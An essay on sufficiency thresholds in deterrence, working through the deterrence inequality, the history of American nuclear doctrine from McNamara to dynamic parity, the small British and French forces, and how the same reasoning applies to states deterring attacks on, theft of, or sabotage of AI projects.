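# Sufficiency Thresholds in AI Deterrence: How Much Capability Is Enough to Deter the Strongest Rival

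## What a sufficiency threshold is and how it differs from parity

A sufficiency threshold is a level of capability at which even a country's strongest rival expects to end up worse off by attacking it, whether or not the two sides are equal. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where officials and scholars have argued since the 1940s about how many weapons a country needs once its enemy has them too. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI). Few states can hope to match the countries that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the rest want to know how far behind they can safely be. No government appears to have adopted a sufficiency threshold for AI. So far there are a handful of proposals and models, some early measurements, and some arguments that no such threshold is possible.

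### Deterrence

Deterring a rival means keeping it from doing something it might want to do by convincing it that it would lose more than it gained. *What Deters and Why*, a 2018 RAND study, distinguishes two methods, which states usually combine. Deterrence by punishment threatens penalties for an attack. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, through troops on the border, missile defences or, for a computer network, good security. The penalties need not be military. The study cites the historian Paul Schroeder on the Concert of Europe, the nineteenth-century system of great-power consultation, in which a reckless state risked losing its status and its voice among the other powers. Schroeder judged that threat highly effective in many cases.

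A deterrent threat needs capability (the means to carry it out), credibility (the rival's belief that the defender would carry it out) and communication (the rival's knowledge of what will trigger it). Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, draws on the economist Thomas Schelling for a similar list that also includes reassurance, because a rival that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back. The rival judges all of these from its own information. Within a year of Hiroshima, Brodie (1946) wrote in *Implications for Military Policy* that "the prediction is more important than the fact." He argued that a good chance of retaliation is enough to deter, and so is the belief that there is a good chance.

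### Three answers to "how much is enough?"

Sufficiency means having enough to do a stated job. Superiority means having more or better capabilities than any rival. A 2020 commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes superiority as a standard requiring the United States to be able to overmatch anyone at any time. Parity means having as much as the rival by some agreed measure, such as warheads or launchers. Joe Buff defends a strict version of parity in Global Security Review's *Strategic Sufficiency Is Not Enough*. In 2024, Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther proposed "dynamic parity", under which the United States would match the combined arsenals of China, North Korea and Russia, both in types of delivery system and in numbers of weapons.

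A sufficiency threshold therefore needs a stated purpose. Preble and Ruiz, in *In a Nuclear World, Arms Control Is the Only True Deterrent*, argue that "how much is enough?" can't be answered without adding "for what?", since the same arsenal can be excessive for one purpose and inadequate for another. They propose an all-submarine force that can do appreciable harm to the ten largest population centres of every nuclear-armed state in a single round of retaliation. With eight such states besides the United States, that comes to eighty population centres. If China doubled its arsenal, the number of population centres would still be eighty, whereas a parity standard would rise with the Chinese total.

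*Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* (Lyons 2026) defines sufficiency more broadly. A sufficient posture must survive and respond, but also provide flexible options, suit different adversaries and theatres, assure allies, preserve some useful uncertainty and hedge against surprise. Lyons admits that nearly any posture could be said to satisfy these tenets if they remain slogans. Buff uses "strategic sufficiency" differently, to mean a force just large enough to destroy the enemy's launchers in a first strike, for example fifty American missiles against three hundred Chinese ones. This disarming standard grows with the enemy's forces, whereas a sufficiency threshold in the ordinary sense concerns a force that responds to an attack.

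### The basic condition

The arithmetic behind sufficiency is short. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, sets it out for a coalition of states that votes on whether to retaliate, but it applies equally to a single defender. An attacker gains $B$ if no response comes and loses $C$ if one does. Call the chance of a response $R$. The average value of attacking is then

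$$(1-R)B - RC,$$

and the value of leaving the other side alone is zero. Attacking stops paying once the expression falls to zero or below, so deterrence holds when

$$R \ge \frac{B}{B+C}.$$

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the attacker and a response would leave it with a net loss, $C$, of 300, both in whatever units the attacker cares about. The chance of a response must then reach 100/400, or 25%. At exactly that point, the attacker's expected gain and expected loss are both 75. Because $C$ is a net loss, an attacker that keeps a prize worth 100 but suffers damage worth 400 has lost 300.

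Aambø's formula covers punishment only. To bring in denial, let $s$ be the chance that the attack succeeds and replace $B$ with $sB$, the prize the attacker can expect on average. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, divides the work in a similar way, with denial acting on the aggressor's chance of winning and punishment on its costs. The condition becomes

$$R \ge \frac{sB}{sB+C}.$$

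If defences halve the chance of success in the example, the expected prize drops to 50 and the required chance of a response drops to 50/350, about 14%. A defender that doubts its own resolve can therefore make up some of the difference with better defences. (The sum assumes that a failed attack brings the attacker nothing and provokes the same response as a successful one.)

Neither formula includes the ratio between the two sides' capabilities. A rival can double its forces and still expect to lose just as much by attacking, unless the new forces raise its chance of success, make a response less likely, or destroy more of what the defender would respond with. Parity does not guarantee peace either. Zagare recounts how theorists once held that unequal power caused great wars and that a careful balance would prevent them, until evidence accumulated that both world wars had begun between sides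 close to parity. The theorists then added the cost of war, which their account had omitted.

Most of the difficulty lies in $R$. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) lists six hurdles that a force must clear to deliver a second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation with whatever survives a first attack. In peacetime, the force must operate at a bearable cost and without accidents. In war, it must survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its target despite shelters and evacuation. If a force has a three-in-four chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, and those chances are independent, it would probably clear any one of them, but its overall chance of responding is only about 24%, just short of the 25% in the example.

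Wohlstetter aimed the list at the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Ten delivered bombs might well have been enough, but Wohlstetter put the odds of one such bomber surviving the attack at about one in a million, even with the bombers dispersed and in strong shelters. He was just as critical of the opposite error, matching Soviet bombers and rockets, which he argued confused deterrence with the ability to strike first when the United States needed the ability to strike back. Forsyth (2012), in *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals*, uses the same method but reaches a far more relaxed conclusion about small forces because he assumes that a surprise attack destroys half of them, which leaves a state with a hundred weapons about fifty strikes.

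Survival is only part of $R$, because someone must also decide to respond. In Aambø's coalition example, four allies each have an even chance of voting to retaliate. If three votes suffice, the coalition responds 31% of the time, which is enough to deter the attacker. If the vote must be unanimous, the coalition has the same weapons but responds only 6% of the time, which is not enough. However, a looser rule also raises the chance that the coalition retaliates on a false alarm.

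The threshold in the example rises sharply if the prize is bigger or the alternative to attacking is worse. With $B$ at 2,700 and $C$ still at 300, the required chance of a response is 90%. Lonergan raises this worry about superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across all strategically important fields. If states agree that it would bring an enormous strategic advantage, there may be no threat large enough to dissuade them from building it. The formula also sets the value of not attacking at zero. With the original prize, a state that expects to lose 50 by waiting will attack unless the chance of a response reaches 37.5%. *What Deters and Why* treats this as a common route to war, in which states attack because they have come to feel they have no choice. It also describes such decisions as gradual and messy, with no single moment at which a leader weighs gains against losses. The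 inequality shows which quantities matter and whether they raise or lower the threshold, but it can't be expected to give a trustworthy percentage for a real crisis, and Aambø calls the model deliberately simplified and unrealistic.

### When the ratio matters after all

Relative numbers matter again once forces can destroy each other. Suppose a defender has a hundred missiles at fixed, known sites, and each of the attacker's warheads has an 80% chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. One warhead per site leaves about twenty missiles, two leave about four, and four probably leave none. In this kind of counterforce contest, where each side targets the other's weapons, the number of warheads the attacker owns matters to the defender. But if fifty of the missiles are on submarines that the attacker cannot find, at least fifty survive however many warheads the attacker builds, and the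 ratio stops mattering. Kenneth Waltz, quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, concluded more generally that if no state can launch a disarming attack with high confidence, "force comparisons are irrelevant." His conclusion depends on that condition, which new technology can undo. Brodie was confident that a larger stockpile made little difference, but he thought that a big lead in the vehicles for carrying bombs could matter a great deal, at least up to a common level beyond which further development might matter little.

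Allies are another reason the size of an arsenal matters. They have to decide whether a protector would fight for them, and they may judge by the visible size of its arsenal. In Global Security Review, Buff warns that a smaller American arsenal could make allies think the United States cannot defend North America, Europe and Asia at once, and lead them to build their own nuclear weapons. That could happen even if the arsenal were enough to deter an attack on the United States. More broadly, *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter* (2016) questions whether a force able to threaten only an opponent's cities and industry is enough for effective deterrence.

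Bargaining is the most disputed case. Some theorists hold that a state needs nuclear superiority to compel others to act, rather than to deter them from acting. Preble and Ruiz (2026) reject this claim in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*. In their shorter article, they cite President Trump's demand in March 2026 for Iran's "unconditional surrender". American and Israeli strikes had already killed Iran's Supreme Leader, but they argue that Iran could easily discount the demand because an air campaign gave no sign that the United States would stay to remake the country. This single case involves a state without nuclear weapons, so it is better evidence about the limits of superior force in general than about nuclear bargaining. Whoever is right, having enough capability to deter an attack does not guarantee that a state can win concessions.

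### Different attacks, different thresholds

"Attack" usually has an obvious meaning in the nuclear debate, but in the AI debate it can mean at least five things, which differ in what the attacker could gain, how likely the attack is to succeed and how the target could plausibly respond.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | What makes it likely to fail | What a response might be |
|---|---|---|---|
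| Military attack | Territory or political submission | Forces that rule out a quick win | A wider war, sanctions |
| Nuclear first strike | A disarmed enemy | Hidden, mobile or well-protected weapons | A second strike |
| Sabotage of an AI project | Delay to a rival's system, or its loss | Physical protection, network security, spare capacity | Sabotage in kind, military force |
| Theft or intrusion | A copy of a model, or its secrets | Information security | Sanctions, expulsions, cyber operations |
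| Cutting off access to AI | Concessions from a dependent state | Other systems to switch to | Withholding something the supplier needs |

The threshold for deterring an ordinary military attack can be well below parity. *What Deters and Why*, a study of how states deter attacks on distant allies, concludes that the ability to win the local fight is "not necessary for deterrence", though enough strength to prevent a sudden fait accompli is often critical.

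Theft is different because a government that loses a model to foreign hackers is unlikely to go to war over it, so retaliation would do the thief little harm. If that harm is 20 and the prize is worth 100, the chance of retaliation would have to reach 83% to deter the theft. Security that stops 19 in 20 attempts lowers that threshold to 20%. Deterring theft therefore depends mostly on denial. A nuclear arsenal adds almost nothing, because few thieves would believe a threat to use it over a stolen file.

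Sabotage is harder to classify because some writers want to prevent it and others want to rely on it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build a system that would give it AI dominance. Lonergan doubts that states can deter development this way, since they would need to agree on signs that a rival was nearing a dangerous point. She thinks deterring particular uses of AI is more feasible, as in cyberspace, where great powers have failed to discourage malicious activity in general but have done better against specific attacks. She also describes AI as closer to electricity than to a nuclear weapon because it works through other capabilities, so it is hard to measure how much of it a state has.

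A supplier's government can cut off access to a service that another country's firms and ministries depend on, but this succeeds only if the dependent country gives in. Having a system of its own may make the country much less likely to do so, even if that system is worse than the foreign one in every respect. But the same system might do nothing to stop an invasion or a theft. A RAND paper on cross-domain deterrence sets a demanding standard for a state that wants protection against everything at once: its opponent must see no gain from attacking at any level, in any domain.

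## The American nuclear arsenal: assured destruction, sufficiency and equivalence

The United States tried to quantify sufficiency in the 1960s. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, decided how much of Soviet society American forces should be able to destroy after absorbing a surprise attack, and he used that figure in arguments about how many missiles to buy. By the mid-1970s, his successors still wanted a secure second strike but also wanted forces equal to the Soviet Union's, so the standard rose whenever the Soviet arsenal grew.

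### Assured destruction

In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on the forces for 1968 to 1972, McNamara defined his standard, assured destruction, as a "clear and unmistakable ability to destroy" Soviet or Chinese society, or both, even after a surprise attack. In an earlier planning document, since published by the State Department, officials had applied the idea to the Minuteman, a land-based intercontinental missile, by calculating whether the force could still do enough damage under pessimistic assumptions. They thought that 1,200 Minutemen would be adequate for 1969, that more would add little usable military power, and that 950 would leave too little margin if events went badly. The United States eventually settled on 1,000.

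In a top-secret memorandum of December 1964, which the National Security Archive has published as *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation*, McNamara told Johnson that nobody could say precisely how much damage was enough for deterrence. But he thought it reasonable to assume that the Soviet Union would cease to exist as a national society if it lost a quarter of its population (55 million people) and more than two-thirds of its industry.

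The figures later came down a little. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, gave the criterion in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* as 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and 50% of Soviet industry. They described it as McNamara's judgement, which the president and Congress had accepted. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book gives two rows of its damage table, for an American second strike:

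| One-megaton equivalents delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |

The first hundred warheads would meet the industrial half of the criterion, and the second hundred would bring deaths just inside the required range. But the second hundred would kill less than half as many people as the first and destroy less than a quarter as much industry. Damage would keep rising beyond 200 warheads, though Enthoven and Smith judged that the returns on further spending would diminish sharply. Later warheads do less damage because planners aim the first ones at the largest cities, leaving smaller targets for the rest.

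These are equivalent megatons because a bomb's destructive area grows more slowly than its explosive yield. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985), in *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals*, give the conversion for a warhead of $Y$ megatons:

$$\text{equivalent megatons} = Y^{2/3}$$

A 100-kiloton warhead, about eight times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, counts as roughly 0.22 equivalent megatons. Delivering 200 equivalent megatons would take about 930 such warheads.

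The number of weapons needed to meet this kind of threshold is easy to work out if the enemy has no active defences, because cities cannot move and the list of targets stays almost constant (Leitenberg, 2026). A list of military targets, by contrast, grows as the enemy builds more of them. In the late 1950s, the Navy argued that 232 missiles able to survive an attack could destroy Russia. Meanwhile, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, was adding 645 airfields to its target list, according to Feiveson and colleagues.

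McNamara could use the damage curve to see where extra spending stopped buying much destruction, but not to learn how much destruction would deter Soviet leaders. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought it would take far less than the Pentagon assumed. In a passage that Feiveson and colleagues quote, he wrote that leaders in any real capital would consider a single hydrogen bomb on one of their cities a catastrophic blunder, and that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". If Bundy was right, the true threshold was about a twentieth of the figure in the second row of the table.

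Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* compares several official estimates of the force needed for deterrence: 232 warheads (Admiral Arleigh Burke, 1957), "a few hundred" missiles (General Maxwell Taylor, 1960) and 400 equivalent megatons (McNamara, 1964). In his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara said that 400 of the 2,200 weapons on alert could destroy a third of the Soviet Union's population and half its industry. He defended the surplus by arguing that planners must assume the worst plausible case.

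Even so, the United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons by the mid-1960s, including thousands of short-range ones in Europe. Assured destruction gave McNamara an argument against buying more missiles, but it did not determine how many the generals planned to use. Their war plan had its own requirements, which had little to do with McNamara's percentages. A Joint Staff review from June 1964, which the National Security Archive (2018) obtained, set a damage requirement of 95% for the highest-priority nuclear targets.

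The percentages were also less exact than they looked. Feiveson and colleagues note that the official calculations appear to leave out fallout and the effects of economic collapse, and they estimate that only 50 equivalent megatons would destroy about half the urban area of the Soviet Union. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a later study, reports government estimates that an all-out attack would kill between 20 and 40% of the Soviet population. Given that range, the same force could just meet the criterion or cause twice the deaths it required.

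### Keeping above the threshold

The forces needed to inflict a fixed level of damage depended on the Soviet forces they would face. In his draft memorandum, McNamara tested American forces first against the Soviet forces he expected and then against much stronger ones. One test assumed that the Soviet Union would spend about $25 billion over five years on a very large missile defence. McNamara calculated that the United States could still meet the criterion by putting the new Poseidon missile on 31 submarines and giving its Minuteman missiles decoys and other aids to get past the defences, at a cost of about $3.4 billion through 1972. The cost-exchange ratio, meaning what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends, was therefore about 14 cents to the dollar, low enough for the United States to afford to stay above its threshold.

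He also compared the cost of missiles that would survive:

| Cost per thousand pounds of payload over ten years | Minuteman II | Polaris A-3 (submarine) |
|---|---|---|
| In the inventory | $4.5 million | $14.2 million |
| Reliable and surviving, small Soviet attack | $6.9 million | $31.8 million |
| Reliable and surviving, large Soviet attack | $62.0 million | $31.8 million |

A buyer who counted only the weapons in the inventory would choose Minuteman, at less than a third of the price of Polaris. After a large attack, however, Minuteman would cost twice as much as Polaris per pound of surviving payload. The cost of Polaris per surviving pound does not change with the size of the attack, so a submarine-based force can meet a second-strike requirement without matching every new Soviet missile.

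However, worst-case planning by both sides gave the Soviet Union strong reason to keep building. McNamara noted that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Americans saw theirs. He estimated that a very cautious Soviet planner, after paying for the missile defence and some new multiple-warhead missiles, would expect to kill less than 10% of Americans if the United States struck first, which was too few to deter by the Pentagon's own standard. The Soviet Union did keep building. In 1966 it had an estimated 310 to 364 intercontinental missile launchers against 934 American ones, and for 1971 McNamara projected 660 to 1,000 against 1,045.

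### Nixon's four criteria

Richard Nixon had campaigned in 1968 on restoring American superiority. A week after taking office, he told reporters that he preferred "sufficiency" to either "superiority" or "parity". The term was not new in the Pentagon: the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966) already listed "Level of Sufficiency" among the topics on which staff should collect McNamara's statements. In June 1969 Nixon gave it an official definition in National Security Decision Memorandum 16, the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969). For attacks on the United States, agencies were to plan for forces that could:

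1. deter an all-out surprise attack on American strategic forces, through a second strike in which the government had high confidence;
2. leave the Soviet Union with no incentive to strike first in a crisis;
3. deny the Soviet Union the ability to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage than it would suffer;
4. keep the damage from small attacks or accidental launches low, through defences.

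The first is a sufficiency threshold as the deterrence inequality defines it, but it does not specify a number. A planner could meet it with McNamara's percentages or with Bundy's ten bombs, and the memorandum gives no basis for choosing between them.

The second criterion concerns vulnerability more than size. If one Soviet warhead could destroy a missile carrying several American ones, a Soviet leader who thought war was coming might gain by striking first. More American missiles of the same kind would increase the potential gain. Submarines at sea and single-warhead missiles would reduce the incentive to strike. Soviet leaders would also have to believe that the United States was not about to attack, since fear of losing their own forces is a reason to use those forces early.

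The third criterion is a parity test inside a sufficiency doctrine. In McNamara's draft memorandum, a combined Soviet attack on military targets and cities in 1971 would kill 30 to 45% of Americans. An American second strike that killed 21% of the Soviet population would have satisfied McNamara's criterion but failed Nixon's. To pass, the United States would have had to add weapons or defences, although Soviet leaders had no less reason to fear its existing second strike. If the Soviet Union then added weapons or shelters of its own, the United States could fail again. The test could also be too easy, since two countries that could each kill only a hundred of the other's citizens would pass it without having much of a deterrent.

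The fourth criterion required defences rather than retaliation, and it applied to accidental launches and attacks from small arsenals such as China's. McNamara had considered a light defence for the same purpose. In 1972, however, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country only two defended sites and banned a nationwide defence.

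Nixon did not want to define sufficiency by a single figure. He argued in *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency* that planning solely around a finite, theoretical capacity to cause casualties would be inconsistent with the "political meaning" of sufficiency. He also wanted American forces whose numbers and deployment the Soviet Union could not reasonably interpret as preparation for a disarming attack. That aim is hard to combine with the third criterion, because one way to reduce the deaths that Soviet missiles could cause is to become better at destroying them before launch, which a disarming attack also requires.

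Some officials thought "sufficiency" meant very little. David Packard, Nixon's deputy secretary of defense, told reporters that it was a good word to use in a speech and otherwise meant nothing. The Joint Chiefs' official history, Poole's *JCS and National Policy 1969–1972*, has a section headed "'Sufficiency': Old Wine in a New Bottle". The alternatives were not obviously clearer. RAND's *Critique of a Brookings Agenda for the Nation on Military Strategy* dismissed both "superiority" and "parity" as vague and irrelevant. The complaint about sufficiency is fair for the first criterion, which named no level of damage, but less fair for the third, which was specific enough to require new forces.

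### The turn to equality

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) made relative numbers harder to ignore. The interim agreement that Nixon signed in Moscow in May 1972 froze missile launchers for five years. It left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. By retiring some older launchers, the United States could have up to 710 on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950.

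By the logic of assured destruction, the Soviet lead in missile launchers under the 1972 SALT I interim agreement was harmless, because launcher totals did not show how many American weapons would survive a first strike. The agreement also left out bombers and did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was ahead in both. But the ceilings were public and unequal, and Senator Henry Jackson objected to them. When Congress approved the agreement that September, it attached his amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces below the Soviet limits. At Vladivostok in 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed that each country could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers combined.

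James Schlesinger, who became secretary of defense in 1973, called the new standard "essential equivalence". He did not want the Soviet Union to open a major lead in payload, accuracy, reliability or the other qualities that make a force effective, though the two forces did not need to match weapon for weapon. He was concerned partly because other countries might notice such a lead and conclude that the Soviet Union was stronger.

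McNamara had left those onlookers out of his calculation. Equal numbers also suit negotiation, because inspectors and satellites can count launchers, and no legislature wants to ratify a treaty that seems to leave its country behind. According to the Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age*, both governments have emphasised parity since the talks began in 1969, to strengthen deterrence and reduce the temptation to strike first in a crisis.

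The critics answered that equality had almost nothing to do with whether either side could be disarmed. Feiveson and colleagues calculated the effects of a hypothetical 1985 attack by one superpower on the other's missile silos, assuming two warheads per silo and 80% of the targeted missiles destroyed. With both sides on high alert, neither could cut the other's strategic forces by more than about half. To begin to escape retaliation, the attacker would have needed to cut them a hundredfold, far more than a modest lead in launchers would make possible.

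Feiveson and colleagues proposed a "finite deterrence" force of 2,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each, when each side had about 20,000 warheads. It would carry about 400 equivalent megatons, and about half would survive a first strike. If all the surviving warheads reached their targets, they would deliver roughly 200 equivalent megatons, the second row of Enthoven and Smith's table. The proposal gave both countries equal forces but based their size on the damage a second strike could do. Feiveson and colleagues were more worried about the command system, without which extra missiles would be of little use. Its designers thought it could withstand at best "a few hundred" warheads before the government lost control of its arsenal.

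### A credible limited response

Parity in numbers did not settle what a president would do after an attack. In February 1970, Nixon asked Congress whether a president should have no choice but to order the mass destruction of enemy civilians, knowing that the slaughter of Americans would follow. McNamara's estimates show why the question was serious. In one of his scenarios for 1971, the Soviet Union attacked military targets and spared the cities. The attack killed 3 to 5% of Americans, and the Soviets held back enough weapons to kill another 18 to 19%.

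A president in that position could either carry out assured destruction, expecting the Soviet reserve to fall on American cities within the hour, or do nothing. If a Soviet leader bet that the president would do nothing, the American threat would fail even with every submarine intact. The threat was weaker still when made on behalf of allies, because a president might hesitate to lose New York in answer to an attack on West Germany.

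Two weeks after the sufficiency memorandum, Nixon's National Security Council issued *U.S. Strategic Capabilities* (1969), which ordered the secretary of defense to study how well American forces could deter and respond to attacks that were less than all-out. A later panel led by John Foster, a Pentagon official, wrote a report that Schlesinger forwarded to Henry Kissinger with a warm recommendation. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), that report became the basis of National Security Decision Memorandum 242 in 1974, which directed planners to give the president a range of limited nuclear options.

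Feiveson and colleagues doubted that more options made the threat more believable. They argued that once the two sides had used even hundreds of weapons against military targets in Central Europe, millions of civilians would be dead and command networks would be collapsing, leaving little chance of keeping the war limited. They also thought that the American promise to defend Europe seemed neither more nor less plausible in 1985 than it had two decades earlier, despite the planning in between. Its plausibility rested on how willing each side was to risk nuclear war.

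They also separated the size of an arsenal from its targets. A country with 2,000 warheads need not aim them at cities, and it could fire five at an airfield as easily as a country with 20,000 could. The limited-response argument is therefore a good objection to a war plan with only one option, but a weaker objection to a small arsenal. Arsenal size does matter when the "limited" response is an attack on the enemy's missiles. In 1985 the Soviet Union had 1,398 intercontinental missiles, so aiming two warheads at each would have required about 2,800, more than the whole finite-deterrence force.

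### Two large rivals

During the Cold War the superpowers could mostly ignore other countries' arsenals, but the growth of China's arsenal has changed that. The Federation of American Scientists quotes 2021 Senate testimony in which Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, said the United States was facing two nuclear peers at once for the first time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and China has shown no interest in joining a successor.

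*Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World* (2026), by Adam Lowther and Stephen Cimbala, argues for dynamic parity, in which the American arsenal grows and shrinks with the combined arsenals of its rivals. According to Lowther and Cimbala, advocates of parity want to keep aiming at enemy weapons, while those who would keep the arsenal at its present size tend to favour a shift from this counterforce targeting towards threatening what the enemy's society values. The choice of targets strongly affects how many warheads are needed. The Atlantic Council expects that if the United States keeps its current approach to planning, the growth of China's arsenal will push it to add warheads. The easiest way would be to load one or two thousand from storage onto existing missiles and bombers.

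In an example from Lowther that Joe Buff recounts in Global Security Review, China deploys a field of 300 missiles with eight warheads each, 2,400 in all. Under dynamic parity, the United States would build about 300 missiles with a similar number of warheads. Under the disarming standard that Lowther calls strategic sufficiency, 50 missiles might be enough. Each would carry six warheads, which provides one for each Chinese missile.

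If each American warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target, a first strike on this scale leaves 60 Chinese missiles with 480 warheads. Using two warheads per target leaves about 12 missiles with 96 warheads, still far more than the number Bundy called a disaster. Buff also raises the problem of unreliable weapons, and adds that many Chinese and Russian launchers are mobile and that the United States is unlikely to strike first. He concludes that sufficiency is inadequate, but his objections apply to a disarming first strike. His requirement that the United States be able to absorb an attack and respond is close to the first of Nixon's criteria.

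A second-strike standard gives a different answer. Suppose that the United States decides it must deliver 200 warheads in retaliation, that half its force survives an attack, and that four-fifths of the survivors reach their targets. It then needs 500. The table shows what happens to each standard if China doubles the field:

| Standard | American warheads needed against 300 missiles | Against 600 missiles |
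|---|---|---|
| Disarming strike, one warhead per missile | 300 | 600 |
| Disarming strike, two warheads per missile | 600 | 1,200 |
| Dynamic parity | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| Second strike with 200 delivered warheads | 500 | 500 |

The last row stays at 500 only if the extra Chinese missiles would not destroy more of the American force. Feiveson and colleagues found that half of their proposed force would survive, and that its survival depended mainly on how many submarines were at sea and how many bombers were on alert, and much less on the number of attacking warheads. A breakthrough in tracking submarines would change the result. A large Chinese missile defence would also change it, because fewer than four-fifths of the surviving weapons would get through.

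Parity also depends on where China stops. The Heritage Foundation's *Advantage Over Parity* argues that China may well build past the American total, and that the United States may therefore need a larger and more varied arsenal. Combined parity has a further difficulty, because two countries cannot both achieve it. Let $u$, $r$ and $c$ be the American, Russian and Chinese totals. If the United States and Russia each insist on matching the other two together, then

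$$u = r + c \quad \text{and} \quad r = u + c,$$

which is possible only if $c = 0$. With any Chinese arsenal at all, each American increase gives Russia a reason to build more, and each Russian increase does the same to the United States. Lowther and Cimbala acknowledge that China and Russia might see collective parity as a bid for superiority over each of them and start an arms race. They consider that far less harmful than inferiority, and suggest easing the fear with weapons whose range and location let them reach one rival but not both.

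Lowther and Cimbala say that no credible estimate exists of what it would cost to match Russia and China together. The existing force and its replacements will cost about $817 billion over a decade, according to the Congressional Budget Office figures they cite.

Their case for parity rests on regional threats rather than a threat to the American second strike. They say the evidence does not suggest that either rival is building a force able to disarm the United States. In one of their scenarios, Russia uses small nuclear weapons in Ukraine, China blockades Taiwan, and the two then strike American forces abroad while sparing the homeland. The president has to choose between a conventional reply that may look weak, a handful of low-yield weapons, and strategic nuclear war. The United States faced the same problem of limited response in the 1970s, but with one adversary.

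Their own short-term remedy for that problem is more aircraft and nuclear weapons in Europe and the return of American nuclear weapons to South Korea. They reject loading three warheads onto each Minuteman III and putting bombers on alert, which Lowther had earlier proposed with Curtis McGiffin. Matching the strategic totals as well makes sense only if the overall size of an arsenal affects who backs down in a crisis. Lowther and Cimbala, relying on the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, believe it does, while Preble and Ruiz deny it.

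## Britain and France: small nuclear forces against the strongest rival

Britain and France could not afford to match the Soviet arsenal, and neither tried. Each wanted a force just large enough to convince Soviet leaders that they would lose more than they gained by attacking. French strategists based the damage they needed to threaten on what the Soviet Union would gain by defeating France. British officials mostly set the requirement as a number of Soviet cities to destroy, and their declassified papers show how often that number changed and why.

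### Deterrence of the strong by the weak

The French air force officer Pierre-Marie Gallois popularised deterrence "of the strong by the weak". According to Fried's *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*, this idea gave intellectual legitimacy to a small, independent nuclear force. A medium-sized country may be unable to win a long war against a superpower, but with a few dozen nuclear weapons it can destroy cities that the superpower would not give up for any conquest. Gallois discussed nuclear strategy with Charles de Gaulle in 1956, two years before de Gaulle returned to power. In 1964, de Gaulle argued that the ratio between the two arsenals had no absolute value, because a man or a country can die only once.

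Gallois also argued that a smaller country is worth less to conquer. Hyland (1985), in *French Nuclear Forces*, summarises the resulting doctrine of proportional deterrence: a weak state can deter a strong one if the damage it can inflict outweighs what the strong state would gain by conquering it. Conquering France was worth less to the Soviet Union than defeating the United States, so France needed a smaller threat than the United States did.

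The deterrence inequality shows how this works. Suppose the attacker keeps its prize, worth $B$, and suffers damage $D$ if the defender retaliates. Its net loss, $C$, is then $D - B$, and the condition $R \ge B/(B+C)$ becomes

$$D \ge \frac{B}{R}.$$

In the earlier example, the prize was worth 100 and the chance of retaliation was 25%, so the damage had to be worth 400. At the same chance of retaliation, a defender worth only 20 can deter with damage worth 80. But if the attacker thinks the smaller country has only a 5% chance of retaliating, perhaps because retaliating would be suicidal, the required damage rises to 400, and the smaller country no longer benefits from being a smaller prize.

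In 1960, Gallois wrote that the destruction must at least cancel the benefits the aggressor expected. By the formula, that much destruction deters only if retaliation is certain. But in 1963, General André Beaufre wanted Soviet losses to be disproportionate to the gains, and a year later de Gaulle spoke of risks "incommensurable" with the benefit of conquering France. They don't seem to have derived this higher standard from a formula, but it sensibly corrected for the chance that the threat would not be carried out.

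The prize for an attacker also grows if a country protects its neighbours. De Gaulle's secret instructions of 1964 told his military chiefs that France should feel threatened as soon as an enemy entered West Germany or the Low Countries, and an enemy that did so would probably be after much more than France. *Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie, 2013), a study of declassified British files, describes a 1971 paper in which Hermann Bondi, the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser, argued that Britain would need a larger threat to protect West Germany than to protect itself. Bondi thought the loss of Riga or Odessa might be enough to deter an attack on Britain alone. To protect West Germany without American help, he thought Britain would need a serious chance of destroying Moscow, or a high probability of destroying Murmansk, Kharkov and Kiev. His colleagues were unimpressed, and one objected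 that nobody would want to explain to the French that Britain had designed its force for a 50% chance of destroying Riga.

### The Moscow criterion

British planners had begun with much larger numbers. A military study group's estimates of how many one-megaton warheads would make the Soviet Union stop functioning as a country ranged from 100 to 17,670. In 1959, a committee on the future of the deterrent settled on targeting 40 cities, which would take 44 warheads and kill 38 million people. Its chairman called the number of cities arbitrary and proposed 10. The Royal Air Force thought 10 was too few, the Treasury preferred a low number because it was cheaper, and ministers chose 15.

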